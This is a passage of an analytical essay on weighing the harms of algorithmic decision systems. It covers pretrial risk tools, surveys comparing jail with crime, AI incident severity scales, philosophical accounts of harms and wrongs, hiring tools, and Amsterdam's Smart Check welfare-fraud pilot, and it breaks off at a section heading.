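| Crime | Jail time the median respondent called equally bad | Crimes that a month in jail would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
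| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

The threshold for jail differs from the one for a biopsy because Stevenson and Mayson count jail as a harm to everyone detained, including people who would have committed a crime if released. They do this because the law forbids punishment before trial. Detention is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of the crime multiplied by its harm at least equals the harm of jail. A month in jail and one serious assault are equally harmful, so jailing someone for a month to prevent one assault would require a probability of 100%.

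Of the defendants that the COMPAS risk assessment tool puts in its highest-risk group, 2.5% are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson calculate in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that jailing them does 40 times as much harm as it prevents. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people who are dangerous enough to detain, though American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day.

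The 2.5% is probably too low an estimate of violent crime. Some offenders escape arrest, and judges may already have locked up the most dangerous defendants, who then can't be rearrested. But even if the true figure were four times as high, the court would still have to jail ten people for a month to prevent one violent crime.

A more serious problem is that *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves murder, rape and domestic violence out of its survey. The paper argues that the survey's question makes no sense for murder, since almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to stay alive, and suggests that a court could assume a figure instead. If a court counted a murder as equal to 40 years in jail, or 480 months, it could justify a month in jail for anyone with more than a 1 in 480 chance (about 0.2%) of committing a murder that month. Few defendants are likely to be that dangerous,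 but the cut-off depends entirely on the assumed 40 years.

### Whether the survey measures the value of liberty

The survey measures how people imagine two bad experiences would compare. Their guesses may be roughly right. Nearly a third of respondents knew jail from their own stay or that of someone close to them, and another third knew crime in the same way, as victims or through a victim they loved. Both groups gave median answers that hardly differed from everyone else's.

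Other results vary more between surveys. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to test whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm that crimes do. According to Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which they wrote with Stevenson and Mayson, women in their survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, but Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. If the difference is real, courts have to decide whether to count jail as a greater harm for women defendants. The four researchers also acknowledge that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, which both crime and jail can cause.

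The last column of the table also assumes that a month in jail is 30 times as bad as a day. That multiple may be too high, because the first night may be the most frightening, or too low, because a person jailed for a month may lose a job or a home that they would have kept after one night.

A deeper objection is that liberty may matter in ways that don't depend on how much people dislike jail. A hermit who wouldn't mind a month in a cell still has a claim not to be put there. Stevenson and Mayson take the courts' own cost-benefit test as given and ask what it would require, so they don't try to measure that claim. Their survey helps answer the question they ask, because a court that wants to keep jailing people at a 2.5% risk has to reject the respondents' comparison, give defendants' suffering less weight, or stop calling its test a cost-benefit test. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts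 already give defendants' suffering less weight. They admit that giving it equal weight seems unjust in some cases, such as when someone has credibly threatened a particular person.

### Adding up harm to many people

The survey compares harms to one person, but a policy usually harms many people, and the obvious method is to add up the harm to each. This assumes that a unit of harm counts the same no matter who suffers it. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first policy's victims are more or less random, while the second's all belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. Most people would think the second policy worse, even though the totals are equal.

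Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty α to the total whenever the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a margin β. Suppose the list includes a group of 5,000 people, β is 0.1 and α is 500. The population average is 0.01 under both policies. If all 1,000 victims of one policy belong to the group, the group's average is 0.2, which triggers the penalty and raises that policy's score from 1,000 to 1,500. The random policy harms about 50 people in the group, too few to trigger the penalty, so its score stays at 1,000.

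The result depends heavily on which groups are on the list. If the list named only a larger group of 20,000 that included the same 1,000 victims, the average would be 0.05 and there would be no penalty. The penalty also applies either in full or not at all, so when every available policy triggers it, the comparison depends only on the totals, even if one policy is slightly unequal and another grossly so.

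Expected harm also doesn't capture how people often judge risk. A policy certain to kill one person and one that gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of death both have an expected toll of one death, but people often find the first more troubling because it singles out a victim. Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hoda Heidari and colleagues to replace each probability p with a weighted version w(p) before adding up the harms. If people treat a one-in-a-million risk as zero, the second policy scores 0 and looks far better than the first. If they treat it as two in a million, the second policy scores 2 and looks worse.

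People sometimes treat very small risks as zero and sometimes overestimate them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. They value a quick trip at 1, a slower one at 0.9 and death at −1,000,000. The expected value is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet most people would prefer the faster car because they treat the tiny risk as zero. By contrast, many Americans overestimated the risk of another terrorist attack after September 11, 2001 and drove instead of flying, which increased the number of deaths.

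Beckers and colleagues use these weights to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events:

- **A:** One person dies prematurely.
- **B:** Five million people have moderate headaches.
- **C:** Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Norcross says that most people would call a death worse than any number of headaches. He then offers stories in which a large number of headaches seems worse than a third outcome, and that outcome seems worse than the death, so the judgements form a circle. Adding up harms avoids the circle but contradicts the first judgement, because if a headache does any harm at all, enough headaches must outweigh a death.

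Beckers and colleagues reply that Norcross describes C in two different ways. When B seems worse than C, the five million people take the risk by driving to buy headache tablets. When C seems worse than A, poisonous gas is threatening a city. People ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the risk from the gas, so they are judging two different events.

That may well explain the reactions, but it doesn't show that a government should share them. About five people can be expected to die in either story. Over ten million trips, the faster car would kill about ten people and the slower one about five, and a regulator who rounded each risk down to zero would count none of those deaths. Norcross himself thinks enough headaches can outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues can avoid that conclusion by listing each individual as a group and making α very large, but the result then depends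 on the size of α.

A causal model and good data would still leave several choices to whoever runs the calculation:

| Choice | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Utilities and the default | How much harm each person counts as suffering |
| The weighting function w | How much small risks count |
| The list of groups | Whose concentrated harm can trigger the penalty |
| The margin β | How uneven the harm can be before the penalty applies |
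| The penalty α | How much extra total harm is acceptable to avoid unevenness |

Surveys and experiments can show which weights people use. They can't show whether a regulator ought to use them.

### Severity scales

Organizations that track AI incidents use the cruder method of sorting harms into levels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model reads the reports about each incident and assigns the levels. The tracker's developers say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an earlier version that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. These differences were more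 common in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those with numbers.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a closely related scale when it asked them how much harm AI might do by 2030. Part of it looks like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Up to 1,000 people's data |
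| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Up to 1 million people's data |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or more | More than 1 million people's data |

Mylius, who developed the scale, says that it does not treat a given level as equally bad in every category. Used that way, it only ranks deaths against deaths and losses against losses. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when an event could do several kinds of harm, which means comparing harms across categories. An accident that killed 50 people and cost $150 million would be at level 4 because of the money, above one that killed 99 people and cost $90 million, which would be at level 3.

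The levels also only rank harms by severity. The scale doesn't define level 4 as twice as bad as level 2, so an average severity has no clear meaning. For example, a catastrophic incident and a negligible one average 3, the same as two substantial incidents, even though the catastrophic one might have killed more than a million people.

Rights are especially hard to fit into the levels. Above level 1, the rights column refers to thousands of people or more. If police jail one innocent man because of a faulty face match, the restriction on his rights is severe, but his case doesn't clearly fit any level. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) avoid this by judging severity by how grave a violation is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right, so an assessor can call the man's case grave even though it affects one person. The principles give no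 formula for combining these three criteria, so two assessors may still disagree about whether his case is worse than a minor privacy breach affecting a million people.

The tracker's developers also note that the scale rates single incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The *Harm Severity* page from an earlier version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker listed only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. That is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because nobody would report a power station's emissions over a year as an incident. Small losses go unrecorded for the same reason. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million users $5 each, the total is $5 million, enough for level 3, but hardly anyone would report losing $5.

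### Values that may share no scale

Each of these methods needs someone to supply a ratio, and some philosophers doubt that there is always a right one. Values are incommensurable if they can't be placed on one common scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz says that two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

A small change to one of two harms can help distinguish being unable to compare them from judging them equal. Suppose a woman can't say whether a month in jail or a serious assault would be worse. If she thought them equally bad, she would choose jail once the stay was a day shorter. If she still can't say, she didn't think they were equally bad. The last question in Stevenson and Mayson's survey asked for the jail time that was equally bad, so a respondent like her would have had to give a number anyway.

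When someone cannot say which of two harms is worse, a believer in a common scale can reply that she is merely unsure, as people can be unsure which of two suitcases is heavier. More information would help with the suitcases, but it is less clear what would help her compare the harms, since even a person who had lived through both might not be able to rank them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be compared even without a common unit. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she says that options can be "on a par", meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. This view still allows confident judgements about extreme cases, such as that ten years in jail is plainly worse than a burglary, whether or not any unit measures both. The same person may have no definite view on whether a burglary is worse than a day in jail.

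Defenders of a common scale reply to both philosophers that, in practice, choosing between harms implies a weight for each, whatever the person choosing believes about incommensurability. A judge, for example, has to jail a defendant or release him. If she jails people for a month when their risk of committing a violent crime is 2.5%, she is acting as if one violent crime were at least as bad as 40 months in jail. Defenders argue that refusing to state this figure only makes it harder to challenge.

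But a forced choice may not reflect any such weight. The judge might have picked almost arbitrarily because she had to pick something. She might also have been protecting herself. Stevenson told UVA Law that judges can face bad press, or even lose their jobs, if someone they release commits a serious crime, while nobody reports on the people they jailed needlessly. The hospital that automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% may have been limited by its number of nurses. In that case, its threshold mostly reflects how many places it had rather than how it compared the two errors.

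One way to tell whether a decision reflects a stable comparison of harms is to check whether the weight inferred from it predicts the next decision. If the judge's 40 months reflected a stable comparison, she should be about as willing to jail people for a week as for a month at the same monthly risk of violence, unless something other than the ratio of harms changed, because a week has about a quarter of the risk and a quarter of the jail time. The people in Norcross's stories fail this kind of test. They weigh the same one-in-a-million risk differently when it comes from driving and when it comes from gas, so a formula that turns each choice into a ratio gives different ratios.

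Many decisions don't need an exact ratio. If one system does less of every kind of harm than another, no weights are necessary. If each does more of some harms and less of others, knowing the ratio at which their ranking changes may be enough. In the illness example, System B does better than System A at any ratio above 3, so a patient who can't say whether the right figure is 5 or 50 can still choose B. Similarly, a judge who can't put a number on liberty can ask herself whether she believes that one violent crime is as bad as 40 months in jail.

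## Checking for wrongs that no metric records

A judge who decided how much weight to give the harm of jail relative to the harm of crime would still be comparing only how badly off people end up. Defendants, benefit claimants and job applicants also complain about how an institution treated them, and some of these complaints would be valid even if the treatment had left them no worse off.

### Harms and wrongs

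The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harms, which set back a person's interests, from wrongs, in which one person treats another in a morally indefensible way. An earthquake can harm people but not wrong them, while a builder who puts up shoddy houses in an earthquake zone can do both.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that most papers about harmful algorithms never define harm, and that even some papers that cite Feinberg merge it with wrongdoing. They give examples of each without the other. When software calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient, the treatment damages her body, but nobody has wronged her. In their example of a wrong without harm, Company A's software rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. Company B hires her, and she would have turned down A's offer anyway,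 so her life is no worse than if A had accepted her. Any formula that compares those two outcomes gives a harm of zero, even though Company A discriminated against her.

Company A's false negative rate counts her only as one more qualified applicant whom the software missed. It would count her the same way if she had been rejected because a scanner smudged her application. Whether someone wronged her depends on what caused the rejection, which the rate doesn't record. Similarly, a false alarm in cancer screening may be nobody's fault, or the clinic may have wronged the patient by ignoring the medical evidence.

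Diberardino and colleagues conclude that engineers should not build a system at all if they can reasonably foresee that it will wrong someone. Almost every system does some harm, so for harm they ask engineers to try to reduce it. The rule against building is too strict if it covers occasional wrongs, since any large employer will eventually treat somebody unjustly. It makes more sense for wrongs that are part of a system's design.

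They also say that the hospital software, which used cost to measure need, wronged White patients as well as Black ones, even though White patients gained from it. That is harder to accept, because it isn't clear what the hospital owed White patients and failed to give them. Feinberg thought that few wrongs are harmless. The distinction between wrong and harm may matter most when someone suffers both and the metric records only the harm.

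### COMPAS without the racial disparity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of complaint about algorithms. One is that a system treated a person worse than it treated others. The other is that it treated her worse than it should have, regardless of how it treated anyone else. Fairness metrics address the first kind, because they all compare groups.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the first complaint at the expense of the second. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and then to ask whether courts could justly use it to jail people before trial. Several objections would remain:

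- The court would be locking people up for crimes they have not committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents.
- Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores.
- Jailing people also hurts their communities, and some communities already have many residents behind bars.
- A better tool may put off deeper reforms.

Narayanan says that people need to debate these objections, and equal error rates would not settle the debate. He does not say that the objections succeed.

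He uses "category error" to mean treating fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm. He thinks only the whole arrangement of the institution, its officials, the people they decide about and the society around them can be fair or unfair. Kentucky's experience with risk scores supports him. After the state introduced them, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the tool's error rates could not have shown.

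But researchers did find it by counting, and Narayanan wants more counting of that kind. He praises the survey that compared jail with crime. He also credits campaigners against biased algorithms with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. "Category error" is therefore stronger than his argument needs. He accepts that unequal error rates can be a sign of an unfair system, but objects when engineers equalize the rates and consider the system fixed.

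### What an institution may owe people

An institution may owe people a hearing. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, the Dutch government presented its automated system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective risk scores. Narayanan uses the Dutch case to illustrate a common failure, in which governments accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data and give them no chance to appeal. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

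An error rate counts only the people the system got wrong, but everyone it accuses is entitled to respond, including those who turn out to be guilty. Two agencies could falsely accuse the same number of people even if only one of them listened to the replies. Hearings need staff, which reduces the savings that led the agency to automate. Narayanan has repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a human to always make the final decision.

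People may also be owed reasons for decisions about them. Amsterdam tested a program, Smart Check, that used municipal records to estimate the risk that a benefit application was fraudulent. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason. The city suspended the program in 2025. An error rate can't replace a reason, because a system can reach the right answer on irrelevant grounds. An applicant who knows the grounds can reply that they are false or have nothing to do with fraud, but she can't do that if she knows only that the program is right 95% of the time.

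The claim to be judged as an individual is harder to define. If a court jails everyone in COMPAS's highest-risk group for a month, the 39 in 40 who would not have been rearrested for violence that month can object that they are in jail because of what people like them do. Better calibration would not resolve their objection, because calibration describes groups. But judges can't avoid generalizing, since even a defendant's own record is useful only if people with such records tend to behave alike. A more defensible claim is that someone should be willing to consider relevant facts about a person that aren't in the file. Narayanan cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that an official can use an unusual case to rethink a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned.

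Individual treatment also matters when many institutions use the same software. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If they all use the same software and it gives her the same score each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases. Deborah Hellman and Kathleen Creel, in *Abstracts* (Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, 2020), argue that one arbitrary rejection need not wrong anyone, but that excluding the same people everywhere is morally troubling, even if the software passes the standard fairness metrics. Researchers could measure this exclusion, but they would need data from several employers.

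Some decisions seem to require someone who can grasp their moral weight. Narayanan gives the example of Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, who came across a photograph of a Black child with White relatives. The caption read "a home is not a home without a pet", and the picture showed no animal. Ferguson could not persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. Anyone scoring moderators against the rulebook would have marked leaving the post up as correct.

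The same thing can happen in court. Judges often override risk scores for moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. If a judge releases a young man who is later rearrested, the release counts as her mistake in a test of predictions. That label doesn't show whether she had a good reason to accept the risk. Ferguson's case also shows that employing a human is not enough. She understood what was wrong with the post, but her manager would not let her act on it.

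Lastly, people have a claim not to be spied on. If a benefits office read every claimant's private messages, it might catch more fraud and make fewer false accusations, so its error rates would improve even as it intruded more on claimants' privacy.

### Hiring tools that pass a bias audit

Employers can demean job applicants without spying on them. Some use one-way video interviews, in which candidates answer set questions on camera and software rates them. Others use games, such as one that measures how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether the scores predict anything useful, such as job performance. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf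 to the background or glasses to the candidate.

A useless tool can pass a bias audit. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would select about half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people in every group. Selection rates and error rates would therefore be about equal across groups.

Narayanan thinks these hiring tools do harm even if no group does worse than another, because they demean candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. A fairness metric applied to one system at a time misses this difference between occupations.

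Narayanan accepts that ordinary interviews also predict performance badly. An employer could fairly use this to defend the tool's accuracy, but it doesn't address how the tool treats candidates. A proper test of validity would identify the worst products. If a product did work, candidates would have a weaker complaint, though they might still reasonably ask to speak to a person.

### Injustice that grows with accuracy

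A tool that predicts accurately can also deepen inequality. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that members of a disadvantaged group have usually had fewer chances to acquire the skills employers want. An employer who identified the best candidates perfectly would therefore choose few people from that group, which would then fall further behind. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Eidelson wrote that such concerns "gain force in proportion to the algorithms' accuracy".

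Suppose an employer has ten jobs to fill and equal numbers of applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. With invented figures, three ways of choosing might give these results:

| Method | Hired from the advantaged group | Hired from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery (on average) | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic predictor | 9 | 1 |
| Perfect predictor | 8 | 2 |

The perfect predictor makes no mistakes, so its error rates are zero in both groups. The realistic one does worse for the disadvantaged group because, as Eidelson explains, members of that group who would excel have less in common with other top performers and so tend to look less promising in advance. Inequality therefore increases when an employer replaces a lottery with predictions, but it need not keep increasing until the predictions are perfect. Comparing selection rates would show the gap in each case, but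 the employer would still have to decide how large a gap to accept.

Mayson similarly argues that racial inequality in criminal risk assessment comes from prediction itself, because prediction uses the past to guess the future. She thinks changing the data or the algorithm is at best a superficial remedy.

Eidelson objects to the effects of accurate selection on society, though he does not think it necessarily wrongs the people it rejects. When a visible group does badly on average, employers treat membership as a clue to ability. Members then have less reason to invest in skills that employers will not expect them to have, which makes the clue more reliable. He says this would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen innocently.

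Hellman disagrees, arguing that a decision-maker can wrong someone by treating the effects of a past injustice as a reason to make her even worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen gives the example of employers who prefer men because women take more parental leave, in a society that has unjustly pressured women into taking it. He doubts that there is a separate duty not to compound injustice, because a duty not to make unjustly disadvantaged people even worse off would cover most of the same cases.

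The disagreement affects what an assessor should look for. If Eidelson is right, researchers can study the injustice by following what happens to the group over time. He accepts that the results could favour the stricter policy. For example, if a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the old criteria might have been better for the group. If Hellman is right, a rejected applicant could have a complaint about a policy even if it helped her group overall.

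### A fair way to mulch the elderly

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire about checking a system only for fairness, accountability and transparency. In it, an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, uses software to find people over 60 with few social ties. Drones collect them, and the company turns them into food.

The researchers play it straight. They audit the software on 900 photographs and find that it picks White men too often, so the engineers collect data on 3,000 more people. These are three of the 30 groups in the audit:

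| Group | Chance of selection before | Chance of selection after |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American transgender men | 1.0% | 51.5% |

The rates are now much closer together, but nobody is safer. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object before it takes them, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable in the decision, including how many birthday cards the person received.

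Near the end, Keyes and colleagues imagine critics who say that the study treats a moral problem as an implementation fault, when the real trouble is that "they're making people into sausage". The satire shows that a system can pass all three checks and still be monstrous, but not that the checks are useless for systems with a legitimate purpose. The satire also relies on readers already agreeing that its system's purpose is evil, whereas people disagree about jailing defendants for crimes they might commit.

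*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updates the joke for language models. It satirizes pluralistic alignment, which means training models to reflect the values of many different communities. In the sequel, a company measures how closely its model matches each community's preferred rate of mulching for women, immigrants, dissidents and others, and finds a largest error of 0.04. The company throws out complaints as outliers, replaces them with computer-generated survey answers, and reports that none of the people it mulched complained afterwards. Hong and colleagues say in a note that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem when that lets harmful systems go ahead.

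### What benefit claimants think

Real surveys can be more informative than the mulching company's. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, people read about AI programs that would decide benefit claims sooner than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others tried to answer as a claimant or a non-claimant would.

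| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

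The British non-claimants overestimated even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' ratings almost exactly. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter to an agency that designs its system around average public opinion. Most people do not claim benefits, so the average mainly reflects people whom the decision will never affect.

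When the British participants read that the AI would be exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. Some of them presumably cared about something other than speed and accuracy, though the study does not identify what. Telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences, although it slightly increased trust, according to the Max Planck Society's summary.

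That result is weak evidence that appeals don't matter. Imagining a rejected claim is very different from missing the rent because of one. A person might also think an agency owes her an appeal whether a human or a program makes the first decision, in which case being offered one would give her no reason to prefer the program.

### Replies from defenders of measurement

A defender of measurement can say that most of these wrongs are harms nobody has counted yet. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, defends this kind of view about indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. He imagines a hospital whose software diagnoses tumours with 99% accuracy for the majority and 95% for a minority. If nobody can improve the 95%, the hospital can make the rates equal only by misdiagnosing more of the majority, which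 helps no one. Thomsen concludes that unequal rates are not bad in themselves, and that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it does.

He counts harm broadly. Suppose a hospital used software to diagnose the majority and tossed a coin to diagnose the minority. Members of the minority would be misdiagnosed more often, and they would feel humiliated if they found out about the policy. They might also lose trust in the hospital, and other people might take the policy as a sign that the minority mattered less.

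Thomsen's account covers humiliation, stigma and lost trust well but has more difficulty with wrongs that nobody discovers. The applicant whom Company A rejected may never learn why, and an agency that secretly read claimants' messages would not humiliate them. A harm theorist could answer that people have an interest in not being spied on, even if they never know about it. But victims who don't know about the spying could not report it in a survey, so calling it a harm would not make it easier to measure. The reply therefore does not undermine the claim not to be watched, or a guilty person's claim to a hearing. Thomsen allows that discrimination may be bad for reasons other than harm.

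Another reply is that researchers can test for many of these values directly. An agency can count appeals, time them and record how many succeed. Researchers can check whether claimants understand the reasons they receive, and adding a bookshelf to a video is a good way to test whether a score depends on something irrelevant. An assessor should collect this evidence, particularly on hearings and reasons. Still, a low number of appeals may mean that people are satisfied, or that they had only ten seconds to object. People who are used to bad treatment may not report it as bad. Individual treatment and moral judgement are harder to test, because a count of how often officials depart from a score does not show whether they were right to. Tests of how well a system runs also cannot establish whether an institution should be carrying out the task at all.

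Defenders also point out that human officials often violate these values. Dong and colleagues note that public servants may discriminate, and that their biases vary from one official to the next. In a study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges made better predictions than an algorithm when they overrode it. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, calls the question of whether humans or machines are more biased a red herring, because AI reflects human bias. But the comparison still matters to an agency that must soon choose between the two.

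Given human failings, going back to caseworkers would not necessarily solve the problem. The claims to a hearing, to reasons and to privacy keep their force, since people can make them against a caseworker as well as against a program. But the demand for a human decision-maker is weaker, because an official who approves every score without thinking offers claimants little that the software doesn't. Narayanan describes a "street-level algorithm" that could explain its decisions, remember past dealings with a person, handle some appeals and pass unusual cases to a human. He thought in August 2025 that such systems were not close, but language models have improved quickly since then. If they become good enough, a claimant might get a real hearing from a program, although people would probably still disagree about whether it understood what was at stake for her.

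### Questions that do not need a number

An assessor can ask the organization that runs a system these questions and judge the answers without calculating anything:

1. If the system never made a mistake, would it still be wrong to use it?
2. If every group had the same error rates, what could the people it decides about still complain of?
3. Can someone who objects reach a person with the power to change the decision before it takes effect?
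4. What reason will that person give, and does it have anything to do with the purpose of the decision?
5. Which facts about someone's life could change the result, and who would listen to them?
6. What happens to an employee who departs from the score for a moral reason?
7. Would the organization be willing to tell people everything it collects about them?
8. Would its managers accept the same treatment when they apply for a job or a benefit?
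9. Who gains if the system reproduces the present pattern of advantage, and has anyone asked the people who lose?

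## Using the numbers to approve, reject or regulate a system

Amsterdam considered many of these questions while building Smart Check, a program that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It tested the program for bias, compared it with caseworkers, and ended the project when the results were bad. Few governments have measured a system so carefully or let outsiders see so much of the evidence.

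### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find problems more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

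The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgement. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

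The city then had to choose a fairness metric. The original model gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the metric in the second row because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the metric in the last row reflected the model's efficiency more than its effects on vulnerable people.

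Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged by the city's metric, but 1.7 times as likely by the false positive rate. The city's figure was lower because the city divided the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating, and those people made up a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. Someone who had filled in the form correctly would have more reason to care about the false positive rate.

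### From testing to the live pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

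Engineers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among past cases that had needed investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the training data between traits common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation.

On the test data, this nearly equalized wrong flags for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

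A city with better data could improve on several bias metrics at once. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but that claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems support.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed:

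| | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such cases will overestimate how many cases need investigation, and a higher threshold for flagging would have helped.

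The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model produced that gap by wrongly flagging 88 women and 72 men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

### The decision to stop

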